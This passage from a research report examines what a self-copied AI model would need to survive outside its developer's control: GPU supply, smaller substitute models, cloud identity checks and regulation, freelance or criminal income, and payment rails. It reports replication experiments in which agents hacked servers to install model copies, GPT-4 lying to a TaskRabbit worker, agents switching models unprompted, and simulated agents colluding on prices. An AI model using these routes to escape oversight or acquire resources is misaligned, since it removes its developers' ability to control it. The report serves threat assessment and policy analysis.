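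The largest customers take much of the supply through long contracts. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029, and Anthropic's payments were due to reach $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). After early 2027, Anthropic's agreement can end on 90 days' notice. When a customer of that size leaves, a lot of hardware comes onto the market. For example, SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, 1,250 times as many as the hypothetical frontier model would need.

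Long contracts can also produce spare capacity. Developers signed expensive contracts to secure scarce chips, and they must keep paying when training pauses (Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). Brokers interviewed in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* think some of these companies overcommitted. One broker said a well-known startup had begun reselling computing power although its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. The resale market was small but growing in early December. Resale adds to the supply available to new customers, but a company that sublets its servers is still liable for the original contract, so it has good reason to care who uses them.

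Supply is likely to grow further. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. New US rules that stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres may also free up chips for American customers, at least for a while. Forty GPUs are about one in 400,000 of the AI chips shipped in 2026. A shortage can make it slow or expensive to get that many, but relying on scarcity to keep a model from running would be unwise, especially since the market changed direction within a few weeks this autumn.

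### How much ability fits on smaller hardware

The calculation for 5 terabytes matters mainly because a model that runs on one GPU can't do everything a frontier model can. The best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are too large for one or two GPUs, so a model that fits on a single GPU is usually further behind.

Air and colleagues make a direct comparison on one task relevant to replication, in which agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

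| Model running the agent | Hardware | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's servers | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 29 of 36 (81%) |

A model running on one GPU matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released two months before the study came out. It did better than Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which succeeded in 16% of runs, but far worse than Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By this measure, the single-GPU model was three to six months behind Anthropic's models in May.

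That estimate probably overstates the small model's relative ability. The two models tied at 33% over few runs, and the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 also had to copy a larger file, the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. The Qwen agents could hand the second half of the task to a fresh agent with an empty prompt, but GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. Each server had a single easy vulnerability and no other defences, and the models might differ more on harder tasks.

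Staying independent also requires more than this task tests. A model that had to earn its hosting fees would need to do work that customers would pay for, often in competition with people who use the best models available. It would have to keep several tasks going for weeks and deal with providers' suspicions. Success at installing a model on a server is weak evidence of those abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also no longer their developers' strongest models, so comparing a small model with them doesn't show how far it trails the frontier in December.

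The same hardware can run increasingly capable models, however. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has as many parameters as the previous version, but it gained full control of the target in 81% of runs, up from 36%, and produced the first working copies. Better harnesses can help too. Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses could match frontier models on some hacking tasks. They also note that both of the newer small models have fewer than 40 billion parameters, which the research organisation Epoch AI treats as the limit for a high-end consumer GPU, so copies could eventually run on household machines.

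### Running a smaller open-weight model instead

A frontier model without access to five servers could instead install an open-weight model on a single server. Air and colleagues list this "model substitution" among the ways a capable system might need less hardware. Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, though the training also takes computing power and time.

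The substitute would have only the harness and any notes the frontier model left, such as a plan, a list of accounts or working code. These could help a lot with routine work, but they wouldn't make a weaker model much better at handling problems the notes didn't cover. A frontier model might therefore set up an arrangement that the substitute couldn't repair.

An open-weight substitute might also have different goals, since a different developer would have trained it, and it might refuse to continue the plan. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs in Palisade's first test of it. Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task, so they aren't a dependable barrier. Still, a model that cared about its own aims would have a reason to hesitate before handing over to another model.

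There is some evidence that agents can change the model they run on. In September 2026 Irregular reported agents switching models without human instruction. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes this as "agentic self-modification". A harness usually reads the name of its model from a setting, so switching can be technically simple if the agent can edit that setting and already has access to another model. The report is relevant to whether an agent might treat its model as replaceable, but it is not evidence that an agent can obtain the hardware to run the replacement.

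### Copying only the harness

An agent needs no GPUs of its own if it copies only its harness and keeps calling a hosted model. An ordinary rented server, or even an old laptop, can run the harness because the model runs elsewhere.

Paying a host per token is usually much cheaper than renting 40 GPUs for one agent. The host processes requests from many customers together, so each time its GPUs read the weights, they can produce a token for every customer in the batch. Each customer pays only for the tokens it uses. An agent renting its own cluster would pay for all 40 GPUs even while it waited for a web page to load.

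The difference in cost grew in the autumn. From late August to the end of November, B200 rents rose by 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%, according to Parekh, so the price of renting that GPU, measured in Anthropic tokens, almost tripled. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses could now get a lot done with a fairly cheap model.

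The agent would, however, depend on the model's host. The host can read the prompts and outputs, subject to its privacy terms, and can limit the account's usage, close the account or withdraw the model. If the host cut off access, the agent would stop working, although its harness and notes would remain on the other machine. By contrast, Air and colleagues point out that a copy with its own weights has no external dependencies once it is running.

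A host can cut the agent off, but how much this matters depends on who the host is. If the harness calls the same closed model as before, the host is the developer or one of its partners. The developer would have to find the agent's account before cutting it off, and many legitimate customers also run agents day and night. Knowing what the original agent had been doing might make the account easier to find.

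No single company has that power over an open-weight model, because several hosts may offer the same weights. An agent that lost access to one host could in principle switch to another, but it would need another account and another means of payment, and each host could make its own checks. Hosts also depend on suppliers. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease computing power from cloud companies and resell it, and that were finding it harder to secure enough for their customers. If a cloud company cut off such a startup, the startup's customers would lose access too, including any agent that relied on it.

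## Identity checks at cloud companies

To rent GPUs, a model that had copied itself out would first need an account, and US law largely lets cloud companies decide what to ask new customers. In 2021 the US Commerce Department invited comments on how cloud companies identify their customers. According to the replies, companies collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally require an email address and a payment method. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises those replies and proposes a common standard.

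### What a company learns at each stage

Sign-up usually starts with an email address and often a phone number. The company sends a code to each to confirm that the customer can receive messages there, but this doesn't show who reads them. The sign-up page may also include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The person who solves it doesn't have to be the customer.

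A payment card is often a cloud company's first link to a customer's legal identity. Banks have to identify their customers, so a cloud company that accepts a card benefits from the bank's check without seeing any documents. A successful charge shows that the card works and the bank approves the payment, but not that the person who entered the number owns the card. If the owner disputes the charge, the cloud company may have to refund it after supplying the computing time.

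Many companies calculate a fraud score, an automated estimate of how risky a new account is. Most new customers are honest, so even a good score produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 new customers are fraudulent, and the score flags 90% of them along with 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 fraudulent customers and 1,998 honest ones. A company that refused everyone flagged would turn away about 22 honest customers for each fraudster, so it has good reason to ask for more evidence instead.

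Low GPU quotas on new accounts limit the damage if an account wrongly passes the identity checks. A request for a higher quota may also lead an employee to look at the account. A history of paid bills makes approval more likely, though it doesn't establish who is paying.

For a large order, a company may ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors and owners, and a description of the project. Government registers can confirm that the business exists and who is legally responsible for it, but the purpose of the order is harder to confirm. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that cloud companies take pride in their customers' privacy, and that some sell services in which the provider cannot see the customer's data. The provider still knows how many GPUs the customer rents, for how long, and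 how they are connected.

How closely a cloud company checks a customer depends partly on how much money is at stake. At the prices given earlier, renting a single A100 costs roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, which would not pay for much of an employee's time. Renting forty H200s costs about $190,000 a month, which is enough to justify several conversations and a credit check.

Companies introduced these checks to make sure they get paid and to keep out known abusers. They did not have AI models in mind, and software already operates many legitimate accounts. The checks might still stop a model, but the company might never learn that the customer it turned away was an AI.

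### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department by executive order to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The concern was that foreign hackers rented American servers for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services and added a requirement to report large training runs by foreign customers.

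In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft regulation covering both orders. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", in which customers run their own software on a provider's machines, and included free trials. Every provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers and would have had to collect at least each customer's name, postal address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account.

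Providers would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, but not American ones. They could have used documents or other evidence if they could form "a reasonable belief about the true identity" of the customer. The same requirement would have applied to any foreign beneficial owner, meaning an individual who substantially controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Each provider would have had to decide in advance what to do if verification failed, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. The Bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

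The draft defined an "individual" as a natural person, so a company controlled by a model could not have truthfully said who controlled it, whatever other paperwork it had. This would have been a side effect, since the Bureau was concerned about human hackers.

In its comments on the draft, i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of a covered service lacked a "coherent and rational scope", that the draft gave too little guidance on what an adequate programme would contain, and that the Bureau had misunderstood which companies have access to customer information. It wanted the department to promote anti-abuse programmes vetted by the industry before imposing any rule.

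The Commerce Department appears never to have finished the regulation. A March 2025 copy of Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not finalised. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the parts on resellers and AI training. A bill drafted in the U.S. Congress in January 2026 would have told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, a requirement that would have been largely redundant if the regulation had been in force. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), calls the lack of oversight a "glaring gap" and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed to fill it.

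### What the law requires in December 2026

American cloud companies apparently still have no general duty to verify who their customers are. Sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and organisations, so many of them check customers' names against the official lists, but a customer could give a false name that isn't on any list.

A new duty to investigate some customers comes from export controls on chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that those controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

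The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must do "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes finding out whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

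Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, and forty come to about 5% of it. But the threshold applies to the total that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies to companies from the listed countries, so a data centre close to the limit would have to find out where even its smaller customers are based.

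The rule could expose a model posing as a company if a data centre asked who owned the company and checked the answer. It is much less likely to matter for a single GPU, and checking a customer's nationality does not necessarily confirm that the customer exists.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would give the Bureau explicit authority to regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences and impose penalties. It would not itself require identity checks, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that implementing it would require more of them.

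*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the House and Senate texts of the bill. The Senate version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, and only by customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS wants to add managed platforms, on which a customer can train a model without renting the machines directly. The House version appears to cover finished software services too, which may include access to AI models that a company hosts. An agent that had copied only its harness would be using a hosted model of this kind.

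A more modest bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). All these measures target the use of computing power on a much larger scale. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, nearly 17,000 times as many GPUs as the hypothetical frontier model would need.

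China has stricter identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires users to give their real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and Chinese cloud companies routinely ask for real-name verification. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires domain registries to verify their customers' details, but its rules for cloud companies, like Britain's 2018 regulations on network security, mainly concern the security of the companies' own systems.

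### A threshold based on training

In a footnote to their 2023 proposal, Egan and Heim consider an AI model as a possible customer, one that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more computing power, perhaps to replicate itself. They write that providers should make sure that those who gain access are "legitimate legal entities".

The proposed scheme borrows from the rules for banks. A provider would identify the company placing a large order, its directors and its beneficial owners, check this information against government registers, and ask what the computing power was for. It would keep monitoring usage at a high level and report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government. An unclear source of funding could count as a warning sign, and the customer might have to explain it or lose access.

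Egan and Heim suggest requiring these checks only above a threshold, set at the number of operations used to train models such as GPT-4. They chose total operations because providers already bill by the hour and can work out the number without looking at a customer's data. A high threshold would limit the burden to a few customers of a few large providers. They were concerned about people developing dangerous new models, and they explicitly excluded inference.

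A copied-out model would need computing power for inference, since somebody has already trained it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typically used for training, so forty of them could perform 4 × 10¹⁶:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶ per second) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years

A single A100 would take about 2,000 years to reach the threshold. No real system runs at its maximum speed all the time, so the actual times would be longer. Even a copy of a frontier model could run for many years without reaching the threshold, and a small open-weight model on one GPU would not get near it.

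A scheme meant to catch such a copy would need a different threshold, perhaps the number of connected GPUs a customer rents at once. A threshold of 32 would cover the forty-GPU example, but also many ordinary AI companies. Lowering it to one would bring in students and hobbyists, and the cost of checking them might exceed many of their bills. Egan and Heim did not want to capture every model, because this would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

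The law would also need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under a 1970s law until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

### What agents have done about identity checks

There is little published evidence on whether agents can pass identity checks at cloud companies. The agents Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 often failed to open even an email account, but those models are now very old. In Palisade's 2026 replication tests, the researchers rented the machines themselves, so the tests didn't measure whether agents could sign up. Evidence on forged documents comes mostly from banking. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including AI-generated identity documents. People were behind those frauds, and the number of suspected cases doesn't show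 what share of forgeries succeeds.

The best-known case of an AI model dealing with a sign-up check dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. News reports often presented the hiring and the deception as the model's own idea.

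According to the log from ARC Evals, the centre's evaluations team, the researchers supplied much of the plan. In their prompt, they set autonomous replication as the overall goal, told the model it could not solve CAPTCHAs, and instructed it to hire someone. They also gave it the login details for a TaskRabbit account. A researcher copied the model's messages into the chat by hand and was ready to intervene if a message might upset the worker.

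According to the critical essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the attempt also failed at its immediate purpose. When the model met two further CAPTCHAs, its reasoning left out the fact that it could not solve them, and a member of staff overrode that reasoning and sent it back to the worker. After the worker sent the last solution, GPT-4 chose to pay the worker before logging in. This delay and the earlier back-and-forth caused the page to time out. The essay argues that a fair researcher would have stopped and started again. Correcting the model is reasonable, however, if the aim is to find out what it might do with a little help, though the result then can't count as something the model did on its own.

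The model lied about having a vision impairment without being told to. The episode showed that a 2023 model could deceive a stranger in a short conversation, and that the stranger would help for a small payment. It was weak evidence about autonomy, and OpenAI said at the time that preliminary tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources by itself. A CAPTCHA also has little to do with identity, since solving one does not require giving a name.

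### Hiring people in 2026

AI agents no longer have to pretend to be human to get human help. They can hire people for tasks such as deliveries, taking photos or attending events on RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026. Its founders, Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani, had 130 applicants by the next morning, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

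JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, by the company's own count. The number of completed jobs would be more informative. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site in its second week earned nothing. But the company had real projects later in the year. Its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies, and a laundromat managed by an AI.

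The site makes it plausible that an agent could find people willing to work for it. It is much weaker evidence that a model could do so without a human backer, since JURIST notes that the agents usually act for a company or developer. That company or developer normally provides the money and can be held responsible.

The TaskRabbit worker had no further obligation after solving the puzzles, but a person who signed a cloud contract for a model would be the legal customer, responsible for the bills and quite possibly for what the machines did. That person would have good reason to ask questions and could close the account at any time. A model that relied on such a person would be running "on its own" only in the loose sense.

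### How firm a barrier is this?

Some people consider identity checks the strongest barrier because a model doesn't gain a legal identity by reasoning better. Egan and Heim's footnote relies on this idea. If providers dealt only with verified legal entities, a model would need a real person or company behind it, and investigators would have someone to look for.

The opposing view is that if identity checks fail to stop people, there is no obvious reason they should always stop a capable agent. Criminals and foreign spies also cannot use their true identities, and they rent servers anyway. The Bureau's 2024 proposal describes foreign hackers using American cloud services for espionage and theft, then quickly replacing the servers they had used. Some commenters doubted that mandatory checks would work at all, because malicious actors were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification".

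The success of human criminals at fraud probably overstates what a model could do alone. A criminal has a body, a face, a real identity to fall back on and often accomplices, and a model would start with none of these. Hackers also often need a server only briefly, whereas a model would need hosting for as long as it ran, and each unpaid bill or complaint would give the provider a new reason to look at the account. However, companies tuned their fraud checks to human behaviour, and a model that could pass for a customer in writing might not resemble the cases they know.

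The size of the order probably matters more than either argument. A company that rents out one GPU may know little about the customer beyond an email address and a working card, and neither American law nor Egan and Heim's scheme would make it find out more about most customers. But a company that rents out five connected servers has a commercial reason to establish who will pay. Identity checks are therefore a more credible obstacle to a copy of a frontier model than to a small open-weight substitute, unless the frontier model can find a person or company to take responsibility for the order.

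## Earning money and paying for servers

At the prices Air and colleagues gave in May, renting one A100 around the clock would cost about $730 to $1,460 a month, and renting two H100s about $3,650 to $5,840. The forty H200s for the hypothetical frontier model would cost about $190,000 a month. A model that had copied itself out would have to earn or steal the money and then get it to its hosting provider.

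### The break-even point

A copy covers its costs in a given month if:

jobs attempted × (chance that the client pays × price − cost per attempt) ≥ rent + losses

The cost per attempt includes marketplace fees, paid software and similar expenses, which the copy pays even when a job earns nothing. Losses are money that the copy had but can no longer use, for example because a customer reversed a payment, a bank froze an account or a host kept a deposit. If a host closed the copy's account every two months on average, and the copy lost $500 each time, that would add $250 a month to its costs. This is a lot for a copy running on one A100 but almost nothing for one running on forty H200s.

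The table assumes that each job pays $600, roughly the average in a test built from real freelance projects, and that rent is the only cost. For the two larger models, it uses the November rental price of $6.53 an hour for an H200.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per month | Paid jobs needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $730–1,460 | 2–3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $3,650–5,840 | 7–10 |
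| DeepSeek-V3 | Eight H200s | $38,000 | 64 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | Forty H200s | $190,000 | 318 |

A copy that only breaks even can keep running but cannot pay for a second copy. If it made a surplus and replicated, the copies might compete for the same customers.

An agent that copies only its harness pays for tokens instead of GPUs. Nearly all the published evidence on agents earning money comes from this kind of agent, which uses a model hosted by a company.

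### Shops run by agents

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first month or so, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell them goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost.

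For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and improved the harness so that the agent could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. Anthropic also added a "CEO" agent to impose discipline, but this was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

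In one message, the shop's CEO agent reported revenue of $2,649 so far that quarter, against a target of $15,000. Even the target would average $5,000 a month, about the rent for two H100s, and the shop would have to pay for its stock out of that.

People also did much of the work, and a model that had copied itself out would have no colleagues to help it. They delivered the goods, filled the shelves and checked every purchase, because Anthropic had chosen not to give the agent a way to pay suppliers. They also stopped it from making bad deals. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

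Some customers would also try to cheat it. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a vending machine run by the same agent, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that runs each business using sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer communication. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

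Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in sales in about four weeks and spent more than $16,000. Mona arranged electricity, internet access, permits for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

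Some of that early spending went on setting up the café, but the café still wasn't profitable seven months after it opened. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, has done little better. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months, an average loss of $8,000 a month. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that the shop's revenue was far below its token costs. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store."

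A physical shop has high fixed costs and needs human staff, so it would be an odd choice for a model that needed to pay for servers. Andon Labs chose these businesses to find out what happens when agents run them. A purely digital business might well do better, but the agents' forgetfulness and gullibility would lose just as much money online.

### Simulated vending machines

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, another test from Andon Labs, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to manage stock, prices and daily fees while dealing with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000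 in the year, or $5,250 a month.

In a competitive version of the simulation reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, or about $930 per simulated month. This is not directly comparable to the human estimate, because rivals take customers and push down prices. Renting a single A100 costs about $930 a month, and Claude Opus 5 is almost certainly too large to run on one.

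The models in that test could email each other, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In an earlier competition, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored hundreds of requests to refund faulty items, but it made less money than GPT-5.5, which refunded everyone. Cheating would probably cost an agent more outside a simulation, because real customers can dispute a charge with their bank or complain to the authorities.

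### Freelance work

Freelance work suits a copied-out model better than running a shop, because the model could do the whole job on a computer. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects from the freelance market, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

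The automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

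Using human evaluators matters a lot. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which gave two recent models more than twice the automation rate that people gave them. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it built was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A paying client might also miss this at first, but would find out when trying to use the file.

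The center capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These caps and the average price allow a rough calculation of profit.

| Model | Automation rate | Spending cap per attempt | Average income per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $37.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 |

If every attempt used the full budget, Fable 5 would lose $55 per attempt and Opus 4.8 would just break even. But average spending was lower, because the center chose caps that relatively few attempts would reach. Token prices have also fallen, and a cut as large as the 49% that Parekh reported for Anthropic would reduce $150 to about $77. In theory, then, an agent using a hosted model may already be able to earn more than its tokens cost.

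The calculation assumes that the projects the agent completes successfully are worth as much as the average project. This seems reasonable, because the center found that success rates did not fall for projects that had taken professionals longer. The calculation also assumes that the agent gets every job it applies for and that every satisfied client pays, which is harder to accept.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks in tests like this one are well defined and relatively self-contained. The agent receives a clear brief and all the files, whereas a freelancer has to find the client, work out what they want, handle changes and collect the money. A freelancer who disappointed five out of six clients would also soon have trouble finding new ones.

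An agent could improve its record by taking only jobs it could do well, if it could recognise them. The center found that its agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a separate agent as a critic helped. Setting a price is also difficult. Before each new action, an agent rereads everything it has done, so its costs can grow quickly. Research described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that agents cannot predict how many tokens they will use. An agent that quoted a fixed price could therefore complete the job and still lose money.

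### Could a frontier-sized copy cover its rent?

The forty H200s in the earlier example could run about 15 agents with long prompts at once. Together, the agents could work 15 × 730 = 10,950 hours a month, so each would need to earn about $17 an hour around the clock to pay for the hardware. The professionals in the Remote Labor Index earned up to about $24 an hour. A frontier model that always had paid work, and did it as well and as fast as a professional, could therefore afford its own hardware.

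At Fable 5's success rate, however, the copy would earn an average of $95 per attempt, so it would need about 2,000 attempts a month and would have to finish each one in under five and a half hours. If each attempt took 24 hours, the time limit in the test, it would earn only about $43,000 a month. It would also need 2,000 clients a month to give it a chance, and about 1,700 of them would be dissatisfied.

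A copy running on one A100 would need far fewer attempts. If it succeeded 2.5% of the time, as the best agent did in October 2025, it would earn $15 per attempt on average and need roughly 50 to 100 attempts a month. It is an open question whether a model that fits on one A100 can reach even that success rate, and the copy would still have to find about two or three new clients every day.

Competition would make it harder for a copied-out model to earn money from freelance work. Customers can buy a frontier model's work directly from its developer, which has lower costs because it shares its GPUs among many customers. As more businesses learn to use agents themselves, they have less reason to pay an anonymous freelancer for the same work. Some clients would presumably still pay extra for a finished product because they lack the time or skill to supervise an agent. A copied-out model could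 also try to sell software or another product of its own. The possible income from this varies much more, and there is little evidence about it.

### Income from crime

In 2024, METR described a threat it called "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents might earn their money illegally.

A simple estimate of what self-copied models might take through crime assumes they capture a share of existing losses. Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024. Renting forty H200s for a frontier-sized copy costs about $2.3 million a year, or roughly 0.014% of those losses, so even that looks affordable by this measure.

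Victims of fraud lose more than criminals gain, because banks recover some of the money and the people who help to move the rest expect a share. A model would start without such accomplices and would have to compete with organised groups that have them. Banks and police also respond when a type of fraud grows, so past losses are a poor guide to what a newcomer could take.

A victim's complaint can lead a bank to freeze an account or the police to ask a host about a customer, and a copy needs to keep both its account and its hosting. However, many victims never report a crime, and an agent can work at all hours for little money. The size of the criminal market therefore makes it plausible that a successful agent could pay for its servers, but it is very weak evidence of how likely an agent is to succeed.

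### Bank accounts, cards and stablecoins

A copy that had earned some money would still need a payment rail, a system that moves money from one party to another. The main rails differ in which parties they identify and who can stop a payment.

A bank has to identify the holder of each account and, if the holder is a company, usually the people who own or control it. Software can operate the account, as payroll programs do, but it acts on the holder's authority and the holder is responsible for the payments. The bank can refuse a transfer or freeze the account, and a court can order it to do either.

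The bank or other company that issues a card checks the cardholder's identity. It can decline a payment, and the cardholder can dispute one afterwards. When Luna buys stock for Andon Market with a corporate card, it is spending Andon Labs' money with the company's permission.

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. They appeal to people who build autonomous agents because software can control a wallet directly. But companies that exchange stablecoins for ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, and most stablecoin transfers appear on a public ledger.

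The two largest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, can also freeze coins held at a particular address, and have done so at the request of the authorities. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize coins. A model that kept its savings in a major stablecoin would still depend on a company that could freeze them.

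### Payment systems built for agents

Since 2025, payment companies and AI developers have introduced systems that let agents buy things. Most of these systems let the agent prove that a person has authorised the purchase.

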